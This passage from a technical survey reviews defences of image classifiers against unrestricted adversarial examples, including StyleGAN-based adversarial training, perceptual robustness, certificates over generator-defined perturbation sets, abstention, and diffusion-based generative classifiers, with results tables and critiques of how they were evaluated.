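Scores that don't use the original photograph are even less informative about the label. ACA's edits averaged 5.38 on one measure of how attractive a picture is, compared with 4.99 for the untouched photographs. FID has the same weakness, because a goldfish drawn in place of a mushroom can be a realistic ImageNet picture.

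The doubt affects comparisons between attacks as well as the absolute failure rates. Jiang and colleagues note that an attack can raise its success rate by letting the image drift further from the original. When they searched for images that were both similar to the original and misclassified, demanding more similarity lowered the success rate. An attack that fools a robust classifier more often may therefore exploit a real weakness, or it may change the true labels of more images.

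## Can a classifier be defended against unrestricted inputs?

Researchers have tried training on generated images, replacing pixel distance with a measure closer to human vision, proving robustness on every image a generator can produce, allowing the classifier to abstain, and building the classifier from a generative model. Each approach prevents some failures, but nobody has shown that any of them withstands an attacker who may submit any recognisable image.

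### Training on generated images

The most direct defence is adversarial training with a generator in place of pixel changes. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, attack a classifier through StyleGAN, whose generator takes two kinds of input at every layer. In pictures of bedrooms, the style inputs $y$ control the viewpoint, the furniture and the colours, while the noise inputs $\eta$ supply random fine detail. The attack starts from a generated image $g(y, \eta)$ and repeatedly moves every style value a fixed distance $\alpha$ in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in a wrong class $t$:

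$$y \leftarrow y - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_y L(g(y,\eta), t)\big).$$

The same rule works for the noise inputs with a different step size. If any wrong class is acceptable, $t$ is the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. On LSUN scenes and objects, the attack took about seven steps on average when it changed the style and four when it changed the noise.

Poursaeed and colleagues then added attacked images to the training set. They kept only images that fooled the classifier within ten steps, to leave out unrealistic ones. The last row of the table is for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image.

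| Task | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 88.9%, 89.5% | 0.0%, 78.4% |
| Faces, female or male | 95.7%, 96.2% | 0.0%, 83.6% |
| Segmentation | 67.9%, 69.3% | 2.7%, 60.2% |

Training on the StyleGAN images raised ordinary accuracy by around half a point, whereas adversarial training on pixels usually lowers it. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the gain to the realism of their images. When they instead trained classifiers on images from Song and colleagues' latent search, ordinary accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. Wrong labels could also explain that drop, since people agreed with the intended label less often for these images than for the StyleGAN ones. The gain from the StyleGAN images may also come from having more training images, since the comparison classifier was trained without any generated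 images.

The strength of the 60% to 84% result depends on whether the attacker could respond to the new training, which Poursaeed and colleagues don't report. If they reused images made against the original classifier, the result is weak, because Song and colleagues' attack images seldom fooled a network that differed from the target only in its training.

The group's 2021 follow-up, *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, suggests that they did rerun the attack. It reports the accuracy of several LSUN classifiers under the same StyleGAN attack, and those trained in other ways scored only 5% to 18%. Images made against a different network would probably have fooled them less often. But a search that continued until it succeeded would leave any classifier's accuracy near 0%, so the 78.4% probably reflects a limit on the number of steps. An attacker who takes more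 steps or retunes the generator might do much better. Dunn and colleagues retuned theirs and kept fooling a classifier through thirty rounds of training.

The follow-up also makes the training images more varied by changing StyleGAN's layers in small groups, so that some images have a new viewpoint and others only a new texture. The table shows accuracy on LSUN under several attacks. Warping moves pixels smoothly, and the perceptual attack limits how different the image may look.

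| Training | No attack | StyleGAN | PGD | Warping | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN images | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Warping | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

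Training on warped or recoloured images protected against hardly anything else, while training on StyleGAN images helped against every attack in the table. The 39.4% accuracy under PGD is surprising, because when Lin et al. and Xiao et al. trained on latent attacks alone, accuracy under pixel attacks stayed below 4%. StyleGAN's noise inputs may explain part of the difference, since changing them alters fine detail much as a pixel attack does. PGD can also badly overestimate robustness, so AutoAttack would be a better test.

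### Measuring distance as people see it

The perceptual training in the last row comes from Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They keep the idea of a ball around a known image but measure its radius with LPIPS instead of a pixel norm. If $\phi(x)$ is a suitably scaled list of a neural network's internal features, the distance is

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2.$$

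To test whether LPIPS distance matches human perception, researchers showed people pairs of images, one second each, and asked whether the two were the same. One image in each pair was an ImageNet photograph and the other was an attacked copy. People gave about 14,000 answers, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each kind of attack, computed from the features of an early network called AlexNet, correlated strongly with how often people noticed the change ($r = 0.94$). Pixel distances vary widely between attacks that people find equally noticeable, so an $\ell_2$ ball that included all the warped and recoloured images would have to be huge.

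Perceptual adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst image within a fixed LPIPS distance of each training image. Finding that image is harder than in a pixel ball, because the limit itself depends on a neural network. The attack therefore maximises

$$\max_{c \ne y}\big(s_c(x') - s_y(x')\big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \epsilon\big),$$

where the second term penalises any image beyond the limit. The full attack tries several values of $\lambda$ for each image. Training uses a cheaper version without that search, and takes nearly the same time as adversarial training on pixels.

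The next table gives results for ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. Laidlaw and colleagues set the strength of the first five attacks so that people would notice them about equally often. "All five" is the share of images on which those attacks all failed.

| Attack | Normal | $\ell_\infty$ training | $\ell_2$ training | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
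| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.0% | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Warping | 0.0% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 2.4% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| Full perceptual attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training included none of the five attacks, yet it had by far the best result against all of them together. Its whole gain over $\ell_2$ training comes from warping and recolouring, and it was slightly less accurate under the other three. On CIFAR-10, one version of perceptual training reached 27.8% against four attacks together (the same ones without JPEG). A network trained on all four reached only 21.4% and took four times as long to train.

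The last row is much less encouraging. The full perceptual attack defeated the classifier on almost every image, even though the defence was trained on the kind of ball that this attack searches. The fast search used in training evidently doesn't come close to the worst change in the LPIPS ball, whereas PGD seems to come close in a pixel ball. The other attacks miss most of the images that the full one finds, so the 32.5% overstates how well the classifier withstands changes that people would hardly notice.

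On LSUN, training on StyleGAN images averages 46.5% under PGD, warping and recolouring, three attacks that neither method trained on, and perceptual training averages 43.0%. The follow-up reports averages of 42.1% and 36.5%, but each leaves out the attack that method trained on, so they cover different sets of attacks. The perceptual attack in the follow-up's table is probably also weak, because perceptual training scored 30.1% under it, close to the 29.2% it scored on ImageNet under Laidlaw and colleagues' weaker perceptual attack.

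Laidlaw and colleagues want a classifier to withstand changes that people don't notice, which is a different goal from robustness to unrestricted inputs. A new background or a newly drawn digit is easy to notice and lies far outside the LPIPS ball. A larger ball would include some images that show something else, because, as Tramèr and colleagues proved, a distance that always matched meaning would already solve the classification task.

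### Proofs over what a generator can draw

A certificate needs a precisely defined set of images. No formula describes every way that fog or evening light can change a photograph, but a generator can learn an approximation from examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train on pairs of pictures, each an original and an altered version. Their generator $g$ takes an image $x$ and a code $z$, and returns an altered copy. The perturbation set is everything it can produce from short codes:

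$$S(x) = \{g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

A set like this is useful only if it contains the real changes. To test this, Wong and Kolter take an altered picture $\tilde{x}$ that wasn't used to train the generator and search for the closest image in $S(x)$. They prove that a conditional variational autoencoder, a kind of generator that learns to compress each change into a code and rebuild the picture from it, passes this test if its training goes well enough. A second test checks whether random codes tend to produce realistic changes, which matters if the generator will be used to supply extra training images.

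They trained one generator on twelve kinds of blur, weather and digital damage to CIFAR-10 images, then ran PGD on the code $z$ and trained classifiers on the resulting images. In the table, "new types" are three kinds of damage that were not in any training set. The last two columns give accuracy when an attacker chooses the worst code within a radius of 3.9 or 10.2. By the encoder's estimate, these radii cover half and three-quarters of the real changes, respectively.

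| Training | Ordinary images | Damaged images | New types of damage | Worst case, 3.9 | Worst case, 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, on pixels ($\ell_\infty$) | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Damaged images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random codes | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst codes | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

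Training on the worst codes gave the best protection and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point. (The paper's text gives 17.8% for training on damaged images at radius 3.9, but its table gives 37.2%.) Pixel robustness transfers well here, and at radius 3.9 it protected better than training on the damaged images themselves. This agrees with Kaufmann and colleagues' results for attacker-controlled snow and other effects.

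A second generator learned changes of lighting from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The classifier's task was to label the materials in each picture. At the largest radius, training on the worst codes gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training on the photographs themselves. Under ordinary changes of lighting, training on the worst codes gave lower accuracy, 41.7% compared with 45.2%.

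Randomised smoothing can turn these sets into certificates. The classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the code instead of the pixels, and Cohen and colleagues' formula then gives a radius within which no change to the code can alter the answer. The guarantee covers every image the generator produces from codes within that radius, but not kinds of fog the generator never learned to produce. It may not cover the real foggy photograph $\tilde{x}$ either, because the generator usually comes close to $\tilde{x}$ without reproducing it exactly. Extending the guarantee to $\tilde{x}$ would also require the classifier to be locally robust around the nearest generated image.

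Smoothing gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Hanspal and Lomuscio aim for certainty in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, where an LVM, or latent variable model, is a generator with a latent code. Earlier work joined a decoder, which turns codes into images, to the front of the classifier and ran a verifier on the combined network. This is slow and can give misleading results. If the decoder can't draw eyeglasses, no image in the test has any, so the verifier may find that glasses never change the classifier's answer.

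Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid putting a decoder in the proof. They proceed as follows:

1. Split the classifier into early layers, which compute features of the image, and a head, which turns those features into an answer.
2. Train an invertible encoder $e$ that turns the features into a latent code.
3. Choose a set $Z$ of codes, for example a path between the codes of a face and its mirror image.
4. Prove that $\mathrm{head}(e^{-1}(z))$ is the same class for every $z$ in $Z$.

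The verifier proved 88% to 99% of cases on paths between two images, typically in a few seconds or less. The cases covered faces, traffic signs and 3D objects, and several classifier designs. When the proof included a decoder, the verifier proved at most 66% of the face cases, and none with the largest decoder.

However, a path contains only a tiny fraction of the possible latent codes, and an attacker who searches these codes can change all the numbers in a code at once. When Hanspal and Lomuscio allowed every number to vary independently, they could prove robustness only up to a change of 0.01, and for fewer than 10% of the images.

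The certificate also does not cover mistakes that arise in the early layers. If a small pixel change disturbs the features so badly that the code lands outside $Z$, the proof does not apply to that image, even though it looks the same as one that is covered. For the face classifier with 99 successful proofs, the verifier analysed a single layer of 64 units in a network with about 6,000 units.

The verifier's results also show that a mistake on a latent code doesn't always carry over to the decoded image. When the verifier found a code in $Z$ with the wrong answer, Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded it and ran the full classifier on the image. Only 34% of these images still produced a mistake on faces, compared with 85% on traffic signs. A short gradient search from the same codes raised the figures to 100% for faces and 92% for signs, so a real mistake was usually nearby. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge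 that any proof over latent codes needs an adequate generator, and that their method can't guarantee that $Z$ contains all the changes it should.

### Letting the classifier decline to answer

A classifier that may abstain doesn't have to label every strange image correctly, as long as it detects that the image is strange. This removes one obstacle to robustness in latent space. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for any classifier, most of a generator's latent codes lie close to a code that gets a different answer. An attacker gains nothing from moving to that nearby code if the different answer is "abstain".

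Brown and colleagues designed their bird-or-bicycle contest around the option to abstain. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* announced it in 2018. Defenders would submit the code and weights of a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers could submit any image, and one confident mistake would break the defence. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days, and the other half to attackers who broke defences.

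Abstaining on every image would avoid all mistakes, so a defence also had to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean photographs correctly. It could still abstain on the hardest fifth of ordinary images and on every image from an attacker.

At least three judges would have to agree on each attack image. The bird or bicycle had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and it couldn't be a toy, a drawing or a sculpture. These rules exclude many images that Dunn and colleagues' definition would accept, so the contest would have been easier for defenders than a fully unrestricted test. But allowing no mistakes is far stricter than any accuracy figure. A classifier that confidently mislabels one clear photograph in a million would lose as soon as somebody found one.

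The organisers began with a warm-up against fixed attacks: two kinds of pixel perturbation and a search over rotations and shifts. Brown and colleagues list the results on the contest's web page, counting only the 80% of images that each classifier had to answer.

| Classifier | Rotations and shifts | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet, no defence | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
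| TRADES, January 2019 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Adversarial training by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, December 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A perfect score here is weak evidence of robustness to unrestricted inputs, as the organisers expected. Their proposal describes a worthless defence that stops both pixel attacks by adding random noise to the image and rounding the classifier's confidence to 0 or 1. The noise disrupts one attack, and the rounding leaves the other with no gradient.

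The main contest was meant to follow once somebody had beaten the warm-up. The last status report dates from April 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an index entry with a copy of the contest page. The organisers were then checking Qin and Uesato's entry and "preparing to launch the full-fledged version". As of late 2025, Brown and colleagues' code had not changed since September 2020. There is no sign that the main contest ever opened or that anyone won the prize, so the public test that would have answered the question most directly probably never happened.

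Other evidence on abstaining is discouraging for locally robust classifiers. When Croce and colleagues used low confidence to screen out unfamiliar pictures, $\ell_\infty$-robust CIFAR-10 networks did worse than a normal one. The pictures came from other datasets, and no attacker was trying to raise the classifier's confidence.

### Building the classifier from a generative model

An ordinary classifier learns only what separates the labels, so it can rely on the water in an image to recognise a duck. A generative classifier instead learns what images of each class look like as a whole. It estimates $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the image $x$ given the label $y$, and chooses the label with the highest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$.

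Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, use a diffusion model for this. They add random noise $\varepsilon$ to the image, giving $x_t$, and ask the model to predict the noise once for each possible label. If all labels are equally common, the answer is the label with the smallest average error:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon, t}\,\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \varepsilon\|^2.$$

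They argue that an ordinary classifier stops learning too soon. Once the network can classify most training images correctly from the background, the loss is low, and further training does little to make it use the animal's shape.

The ducks and hens from the earlier example illustrate this. Suppose the background (+5 for water, −5 for land) now matches the animal in 95% of pictures, and the shape averages +1 for ducks and −1 for hens, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An ordinary linear classifier, starting from zero weights, first changes each one in proportion to the average product of label and feature, which is 1 for shape and 4.5 for background. A duck on land then scores $1 - 4.5 \times 5 = -21.5$, so the classifier labels it a hen. More training could correct this, but the 95% of pictures with a matching background already have almost no loss.

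A simple generative classifier fits a normal distribution to each feature in each class. This gives each feature a weight equal to the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. The weight is $2/0.04 = 50$ for shape and $9/4.75 \approx 1.9$ for background, so the duck on land scores $50 - 1.9 \times 5 = 40.5$ and is classified correctly. Shape gets the larger weight because it varies far less within each class, even though the background differs more between classes. Li and colleagues find the same preference for low-variance features in their own analysis of normally distributed data. They also find that an ordinary classifier can do better than a generative one for some combinations of spurious and noisy features.

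The table shows their results on four image datasets. For Waterbirds, "shifted" accuracy is accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. For CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, it is accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender. The tissue slides come from a hospital that supplied no training images, and the satellite figure is for the worst region in a later period. "Best alternative" is the best of three methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious cues.

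| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, standard | Ordinary accuracy, generative | Shifted, standard | Shifted, best alternative | Shifted, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

The gain on Waterbirds is very large. Moayeri and colleagues found on the same dataset that $\ell_2$ adversarial training makes networks depend more on the background. On CelebA, the generative classifier beat the best alternative by only half a point. All the networks were trained from scratch on the same data, but the standard ones were ResNets and the generative one had a diffusion model's architecture, which could account for part of the difference.

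None of these tests included an attacker. Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier has robustness certificates on CIFAR-10, but they cover only small $\ell_2$ changes, and the evidence for resisting spurious cues comes from different models. Such a classifier is also difficult to test properly. With 1,000 classes and 100 noise samples for each, classifying one image would take 100,000 runs of the network, and the random noise makes gradients unreliable.

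The attacks that use diffusion models may also be a poor test. They keep a picture of a mushroom close to what a diffusion model would generate for "mushroom", and a defender with a similar model would tend to label it correctly. A better attack would search for pictures that people clearly recognise but to which the defender's model assigns a higher probability under another label.
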